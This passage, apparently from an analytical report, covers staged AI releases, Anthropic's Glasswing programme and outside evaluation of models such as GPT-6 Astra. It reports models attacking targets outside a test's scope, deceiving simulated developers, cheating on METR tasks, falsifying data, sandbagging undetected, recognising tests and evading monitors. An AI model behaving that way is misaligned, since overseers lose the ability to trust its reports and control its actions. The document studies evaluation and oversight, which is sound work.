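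For a fault as rare as this, staging can cost far more than it saves. If the new model certainly has the fault and is worth $100 a day to each firm, holding 990,000 firms back for ten days while 10,000 try it costs the waiting firms $990 million. Releasing it to everyone at once and withdrawing it after one day would cause about ten accidents instead of one. Staging would be worth it only if each accident avoided cost more than about $100 million, far more than any deleted database in the previous section.

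An agent released to a small first group might still harm people outside it. The small group helps somewhat, because 10,000 firms give the agent a hundredth as many opportunities to attack outsiders as a million firms do. But two weeks without an incident is weak evidence that the model is safe, and the full danger returns when the developer opens access to everyone.

### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

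Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April that it would not offer the general-purpose model to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. Eleven outside organisations would first use it to repair their own software: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

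The best evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous comes from Anthropic's own test, which gave each model 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6, its predecessor on sale, succeeded only twice. Help Net Security (2026) pointed out in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* that the test removed some of Firefox's defences and that nobody had independently repeated it. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted the case for restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

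Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, but the head start still felt short at Microsoft. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* draws on a recording of a mid-May meeting at which an engineering manager told staff that 31 May "is considered the day when the rest of the world will have caught up". That was 54 days after the announcement. The software industry normally allows 90 days to fix a single reported flaw before the details are published. Microsoft later played down the date. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that his company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of its lead.

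In an update on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In October Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, which partners found between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that this figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, but outsiders cannot check either figure.

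The Microsoft documents are more useful because the company did not write them for the public. In April alone the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. As of mid-May Microsoft had not yet patched most of the serious flaws the model had found across several popular products, and the SharePoint team planned to get to the "important" ones in August. Microsoft patched more than 200 flaws in June and more than 600 on 14 July, both records at the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, studied a spike in severe published flaws at 21 large organisations and attributed part of it to flaws becoming easier to find.

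Anthropic itself also scanned open-source software, and it publishes a running count. The dispute over how well Glasswing has worked is mostly about this part of the project, which is the only part outsiders can examine.

| What happened | Number | As of | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners found flaws of any severity | At least 129,000 | April to July | Anthropic, from a survey of some partners |
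| Microsoft found critical or important flaws in SharePoint | 231 | April | Microsoft, in internal slides |
| Claude flagged suspected flaws in open-source software | 37,966 | 2 November | Anthropic |
| Outside security firms reviewed suspected flaws | 6,376, of which 6,009 were real | 2 November | Anthropic, using the firms' verdicts |
| Maintainers received reports | 5,087 | 2 November | Anthropic |
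| A patch followed the report | 629 | 2 November | Anthropic |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". The trade press repeated the number (e.g. Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas 629 includes patches by maintainers who never answered the report. The larger number may slightly overstate Anthropic's results, since it counts any patch that landed after a report, whatever prompted it. Even 629 is only one in eight of the flaws reported.

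VulnCheck also took more than 1,600 duplicate entries as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. This criticism seems mistaken, because Anthropic's glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. Other criticisms are stronger. The model had overstated the severity of 13 of the first 27 flaws to receive an official public identifier. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports outright. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search of his own, so neither is disinterested.

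VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders repaired the flaws before attackers found them. Nobody can yet tell which explanation is right, or how many attacks the head start prevented.

The speed of repair depended on who owned the code. Companies using Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, fixed over 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. By 22 May, volunteers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Holding the model back for another month would have helped Microsoft, which had staff working through a queue, more than it would have helped volunteers who could not keep up with the reports they already had.

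### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. It also split the release by feature. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI says the version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

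This arrangement inconveniences ordinary users much less than Anthropic's did, since a firm that wants help with spreadsheets waits only a few days. A stage that short can catch only faults that appear immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, so most of the protection has to come from the restriction on hacking. That restriction works only if OpenAI's filters can distinguish attackers from defenders. In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had filters strong enough to prevent severe misuse of a model like Mythos. Filters that err towards refusal can also block defenders, as happened when commercial models would not help Hugging Face analyse the July break-in.

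Anthropic has since moved towards a similar system. From 6 October, its most capable models had three levels of access for vetted security workers, depending on whether they defend systems, attack them with the owner's permission, or test safety-critical systems such as power grids. Glasswing partners moved into the last group, which is the least restricted, and Anthropic and the US government vet members together.

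### Who goes first

The Glasswing list looks much like a list of the largest American technology companies, and early access gives those chosen more than security. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against hackers, and for about two months they had a tool that most of their competitors lacked, with Anthropic paying part of the cost. Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented in the first group. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). The announcement described the new organisations without naming them, which makes it hard for anyone left out to challenge the choice.

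Anthropic chose the June partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with Microsoft makes sense on that basis, because a hospital that uses SharePoint benefits from Microsoft's repairs without having access to the model, but it doesn't help a firm that runs its own software. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. The October programme is fairer in this respect, since individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for its defensive level. Small firms still need someone on staff who can act on what the model finds.

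A group chosen for its security work is also a poor sample of later customers. Glasswing's engineers mostly pointed the model at code and checked the results, so they were unlikely to discover what happens when a law professor asks it to renumber his lecture notes and leaves it unattended. To find ordinary faults, a developer would do better to draw its first group at random from customers who volunteer, including small firms, and to add different kinds of users at each stage. A model with dangerous hacking skills should instead go first to people the developer has vetted. If a model might have both problems, the developer needs two first groups, one vetted and one drawn at random.

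Staged release does not restrict internal deployment. According to a forum discussion started by the user joanv, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview as an agent since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The slower releases favoured by the opinion piece in Observer would not have changed that.

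## Independent evaluation before release: what it finds and what it misses

Releasing a model first to a small group of customers reveals only the faults they happen to encounter, and by then the developer's staff may have used the model for weeks. Outside evaluators can start earlier and look for faults deliberately, for instance by giving an agent a task it can't complete and watching what it tries instead. Their findings depend heavily on what the developer lets them see.

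### Three grades of access

In the simplest outside test, the evaluator uses an ordinary interface like the one customers have, sets the model tasks, and records its answers and actions. The evaluator learns nothing about how the developer trained the model and may not see the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Such a test can be very short. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days on GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them, according to OpenAI's safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The developer may also control publication. At Anthropic, the biosafety non-profit SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs the company's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

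Evaluators can learn more by testing a model without its safeguards. Frontier models refuse many dangerous requests and separate filters block others, so testing the public version can't show what the model would do for someone who got past both. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these restrictions, along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's safety claims (METR, 2026). Internal documents can matter as much as the model. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its 2025 sabotage risk assessment with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). These evaluations take longer. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

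Embedded evaluators work inside the company. Amodei wants them to check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Access to training matters because the worst behaviour may come from a model that is never released, like the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for this work and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

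| | Ordinary interface | Safeguards removed, documents supplied | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Answers and actions, sometimes the reasoning | The unrestricted model, its reasoning, risk reports or answers to questions | Training data, checkpoints, monitoring systems, incidents, staff |
| How long | Three days for Apollo with Astra | Four weeks for METR with GPT-5 | Three weeks in OpenAI's pilot; four months for Apollo |
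| Who pays | Varies | The UK government for its own institute; grants for METR | Anthropic for Accenture; non-profits may pay their own way |
| Who may publish | The evaluator, with permission | The evaluator; OpenAI reviewed METR's text first | The evaluator, after limited redactions |

None of these evaluators can block a release. After a bad result, the developer decides whether to repair the model, restrict it, delay it or release it anyway. The evaluator can pressure the developer only by publishing its findings, and only as far as their agreement allows.

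### What the testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. AISI had seen earlier models attack real open-source projects during hacking tests, so it simulated that situation. It gave Astra a very hard hacking task, told it that previous attempts had failed, and left what looked like an open internet connection. Other language models produced all the responses Astra received, so it could not reach any real system. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity.

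Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The targets were outside the scope of the exam. Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. Unlike the two older models, it often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and in some runs it treated this as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

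OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for what seems to be the same evaluation, 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the two rates may come from different versions of the test. The card also reports that attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs when AISI's instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly. At that rate, about five of 1,200 agents, the number in OpenAI's July tests, would still attack somebody.

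AISI's ranking of the models is the reverse of OpenAI's. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, citing two tests. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 serious violations by Astra, compared with 73 by Sol. It also planted a forbidden shortcut in the hardest problems of a hacking exam, which Sol attacked in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. AISI's and OpenAI's results can both be true, since a model may behave better in everyday coding and worse when a hard task appears to offer a way onto the internet. But OpenAI designed the shortcut test after its own accident, and AISI got a very different result by testing a different situation. This is probably the episode's best argument for independent evaluation.

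METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June produced three incompatible results, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR gives a model coding tasks that take people from minutes to a day, and estimates its "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

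| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but the independent evaluator relied partly on the developer's numbers to reach it. Other testers also have trouble getting robust measurements. In July, AISI's *Blog* reported cheating in all of AISI's evaluations of hacking ability.

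Evaluators also struggle to build tests that stay hard. AISI spent five months on a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. It expected no model released in 2026 to break in, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and Sol always failed.

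The result is weaker evidence about real companies than it seems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that the network was small, lacked some common protections and had no human defenders on duty. An error in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI also said that larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

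These runs also show why a short test window matters. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, more than half of the three days that Apollo had with the same model. An evaluator can run many copies at once, and Apollo managed 30,000 runs of a single scenario, but it probably lacked time to invent other scenarios, read the results and try again.

### Models that recognise a test

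Evaluators test models to learn how they will behave in use, but models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. The test environment can also reveal that a model is being tested. In April, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name and who was operating it, despite precautions.

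A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. A model that behaves well only under observation will look safer than it is. AISI's simulation could have the opposite bias, because Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that nothing around it was real, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the 29.2% would overstate the danger. AISI treats this as the main limitation of its result. This possibility is only partly reassuring, because other companies' models have attacked parts of a real environment after wrongly concluding that those parts were simulated.

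A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning referred to evaluation far less often than GPT-5.5's, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports OpenAI's warning that Sol might have been better at keeping such references out of its reasoning. Tests of ability can also mislead, because a model may underperform on purpose. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reported that GPT-5 would sometimes do this to avoid losing abilities it needed for a longer-term goal. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it.

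METR anticipated this difficulty in June. It considered Sol's obvious cheating a mildly good sign because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR also warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra then misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's tests, and its reasoning revealed less of the misbehavior that remained. Either better training or better concealment could explain the drop in violations. OpenAI has found no evidence of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, which makes concealment on long, complicated tasks less likely, but it acknowledges that Astra could evade its monitors in some adversarial tests.

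Evaluators can make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI found no unprompted sabotage by Astra in this suite. OpenAI's replay of staff tasks goes further by starting from real work. Another model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records. Astra still had 57% fewer serious violations than Sol after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Outsiders can't run such replays without the developer's private records, which is one practical reason to put evaluators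 inside the company.

### Whether a bad result changes a release

The case for delay depends on somebody acting on what a test finds. The clearest recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision before the fault had harmed any customer.

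However, OpenAI ran these tests itself. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the suspension to the kind of behaviour that AISI had found in Astra, and AISI's result may have made OpenAI look harder for it in the successor. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution by then, after the July break-in and a further incident on 20 September. The shelving is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on bad test results, but weak evidence that outsiders can make it do so. Customers also didn't have to wait long, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

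The original Astra is the opposite case. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo looked for strategic deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. But Apollo believed that these low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation so often and the three days of testing were so short. These findings support a narrower claim than the critics' charge that OpenAI released Astra although the testers could not settle whether it was safe.

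The critics are right that OpenAI released Astra with an important question open. But Apollo was testing whether the model deceives, not its overall safety or whether OpenAI's filters would stop a criminal from using it. OpenAI justified the release by pointing to its other tests, in which Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol, and it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model with tools. AISI accepted that the normal safeguards are designed to block the attacks it had seen, though it thought that further containment and monitoring might be needed. Giving Apollo a few more weeks would have reduced the doubt but delayed the release, and an inconclusive result gives a company no particular reason to wait.

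OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability had more effect because the company had decided beforehand how to respond to such a finding. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level, at which its safety rules require stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. It halted internal work that didn't meet those requirements until the work complied. A government's findings can carry similar weight, as they did in the restricted rollout of GPT-5.6. These are only a few cases, but in each of them the finding was backed by a rule or an authority, which voluntary outside testers have lacked.

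The public also tends to learn the results late. OpenAI's card mentioned the attacks in AISI's simulation on the day of release, but AISI published its comparison with the older models 25 days later. The Zero Energy results appeared about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, even though AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI presumably knew the results earlier, but the owners of the networks at risk did not.

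### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI tried out the arrangement on a small scale before either company made a public commitment. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used devices that stayed there. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents carry out hundreds of actions unmonitored.

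OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The exercise was still productive for two people working three weeks. A METR employee did a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found several new weaknesses. Developers seem quite willing to fix such faults, which is unsurprising because repairing a monitoring system costs far less than postponing a launch.

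Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and named Accenture as the first, with its specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to those of its own risk-assessment teams. It also encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR may publish its judgements of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

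These terms are much better than the ones METR had for its test of Sol. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on that test. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, and it warned readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

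On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for its own programme with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will monitor training runs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information but cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable.

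Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This restriction could matter a good deal, though Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access, whereas OpenAI's assessors get only the access each evaluation needs. This matters because an evaluator with a fixed question may never see the incident that should have prompted a different one. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' forbidden messages weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider assigned to another topic probably wouldn't have asked about them, but one with an employee's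 freedom to look around might have.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei defends embedded evaluators by comparing them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Bank examiners and METR researchers can both watch how decisions are made, which a finished product doesn't reveal, and both can return to a problem later. But bank supervisors work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. Anthropic invited METR, chose the terms, and could presumably end the arrangement.

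Bank supervision also has more people and decades of settled procedure, with whole teams of examiners resident at large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he would treat their findings as those of a pilot. John Strand, who owns another security firm, hopes the arrangement will become standard across the industry. Both can be right, since even a small team can discover something serious, but finding nothing in the parts it had time to read is weak evidence about the rest.

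Hiring large firms would supply more people but make evaluation somewhat less independent. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may do the job honestly, but a critical report could hurt a valuable partnership, and readers can't easily tell whether that risk affected its judgement. METR has less of this problem. Its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, though METR still needs the developers' permission to enter.

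More funding doesn't quickly produce more qualified evaluators. Since late July, METR alone has investigated the Hugging Face break-in, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, testified to the US Senate, joined OpenAI's programme and moved six researchers into Anthropic. Its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. The shortage also means that a few organisations learn the secrets of rival companies. Reuters reports that developers worry evaluators might carry those secrets to competitors.

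The worry has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, one involving a stolen access key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. AISI has reported that agents in one of its own tests acted against real people and organisations. If more evaluators had deeper access, they would therefore need better security, which most small non-profits would find expensive.

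## What a delay costs the developer

Developers readily fix monitoring faults that evaluators find, because the fixes cost little. Postponing a model costs more, but companies rarely publish figures showing how much. Anthropic had to publish some in its prospectus, the document that sets out a company's finances and risks for investors before it sells shares to the public. It filed the prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than an executive's posts. Its warnings deserve a little less trust than its figures, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of to protect against such suits.

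### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is growth of about 47%, down from 145% in the second quarter. The commonly quoted 45% is based on an early third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026) used in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

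TechCentral.ie reports that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, and that the company credits each new version of Claude with raising sales. Google and Meta can rely on advertising income while they postpone a model, but Anthropic gets nearly all its income from its AI tools.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on further growth. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at about $447.5 billion.

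Anthropic could get out of some of these contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that it can cancel a lease with SpaceX from 2027 at 90 days' notice. But it must pay for its non-cancellable contracts whether or not it uses the computers, and TechCentral.ie counts at least $417 billion of firm commitments. These fixed costs make a missed sale more damaging than it would be at a company whose costs fall along with its revenue. Anthropic did have about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, so it could still pay its bills after a few weeks of poor sales.

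Anthropic also warns in its prospectus, TechCentral.ie reports, that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators, but to pacing only if the whole industry takes part. He also notes that the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A delay in using its own model could therefore cost Anthropic more than a delay in selling it.

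### A six-week delay at its most expensive

The figures allow a rough upper bound on the growth that a late release would cost. Suppose that all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models, so that revenue stands still until the next one arrives. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 45% over a 13-week quarter, a release six weeks late leaves it short of its path by

$$1 - 1.45^{-6/13} \approx 0.16,$$

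or about 16%. Anthropic earned an average of about $184 million a day in the third quarter, and 16% of that is about $29 million a day.

The total loss depends on how long revenue stays below its old path. The shortfall grows gradually over the six weeks, so if revenue returned to that path on the day of release, Anthropic would have lost about $700 million. If revenue only resumed its growth from the lower level, the company would keep losing at least $29 million a day, or about $1.2 billion every six weeks. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so either sum would show clearly in its results, but both are less than 1% of its cash.

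A delay could also drive away Anthropic's existing customers, a loss this calculation leaves out. According to Muppidi and Hirsch, five customers accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. Losing one of those five would cost about $9 million a day on average. A customer that had rebuilt its software around a rival's model might not come back after the delay.

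### Why the true loss is probably lower

The 80% figure overstates how much Anthropic depends on new models. Customers usually move to the newest version when it comes out, so its share of revenue rises quickly even if they would have kept paying for the old one. Anthropic also releases models so often that if one were six weeks late, several others on sale would still be less than six months old.

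The best evidence that revenue can grow without the newest model comes from Anthropic's delay. It held its Mythos-class models back from general sale between February and June 2026, and its second-quarter revenue still grew by 145%. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, but the example's assumption that revenue stands still until the new model arrives did not hold that spring.

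Much of the growth came from wider use. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from just over 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year before. Some of this expansion was due to better models, but a firm still rolling out Claude to its staff doesn't need to stop because the next version is late.

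A delay costs a developer less when it is short of computing capacity, since it can use the same machines to serve customers of its older models. Anthropic spent $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, a main cause of the quarter's loss was $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which was much more expensive than capacity under long contracts. If demand fell, Anthropic could buy less of this short-term capacity. These savings would shrink if it later had more capacity than its customers used.

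New models do not guarantee growth either. Anthropic released several in the third quarter, but its growth still fell to less than a third of the previous quarter's rate. Mowshowitz blames customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Anthropic's data retention terms for Fable users, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and he mentions a possible seasonal dip. If he is right, a model's quality matters more than its exact release date. A delay of a few weeks might even pay for itself if the developer used it to improve a model that customers would otherwise have disliked.

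### The delays that companies report

In October, Amodei gave the most specific account of a costly delay, in reply to a critic at Encode AI, an advocacy group. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos from general sale until it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He also said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological filters as a selling point against it. He was defending Anthropic in a dispute over a bill it had drafted, and nobody outside the company has measured the lead he says it gave up.

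| Delay in 2026 | Stated reason | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from general sale, February to June | Stronger safeguards against hacking | The April announcement and the June launch, but not the size of the lead |
| OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks in August, and held its largest planned run until 28 August | Security, after finding how well Astra could hack | When Astra went on sale, but not the training schedule |
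| Meta delayed its Muse model, as Mark Zuckerberg said in September | Safety and security | The launch date, but not the original plan |
| Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January | Protection of the weights, and alignment | The October prospectus, but not the original date |

None of the companies has published an estimate of the revenue it lost. Meta probably lost the least, since it earns its money from advertising. The OpenAI pauses stopped training but not sales, so any lost revenue would come from an improved model reaching customers later than planned.

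Anthropic's postponement of pretraining will also cost it nothing until the new model would have gone on sale. Meanwhile, it is still selling its existing models, and it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors five weeks before Amodei presented the same delay as safety leadership. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, confirms that the October filing disclosed the delay.

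This timing makes Amodei's essay look like good publicity, but it also makes the delay easier to believe. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false prospectus would carry legal risk. The newsletter's stronger complaint is that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is finished. The METR researchers who now work inside the company are well placed to see when training starts, so outsiders may eventually get some confirmation.

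The sceptics also point to the share price. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, 30 November. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites the Financial Times for a rise of 8%, to $99. Tech Trenches concludes that the market did not see the six-week delay as a cost, though it concedes that other buying may explain part of the rise. MSCI, whose share indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced those funds to buy the shares.

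The share price is weak evidence of whether the delay was costly. Investors had known about the delay for a month, so they may already have allowed for it. Even the $1.2 billion cost in the example above would be hard to detect, because it is only about 0.1% of the value of a company worth roughly $1 trillion, and a share price can move by far more than that in an ordinary hour.

The postponement also may not have been a pure sacrifice, because one of its aims was to make the model's weights harder to steal. A thief with the weights could run the model without paying to train it, which would destroy much of Anthropic's lead at once. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports Amodei's statement that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic benefits from those repairs as much as the public does, and a prudent company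 might have made them even if it had no concern for public safety.

### Losing ground to American rivals

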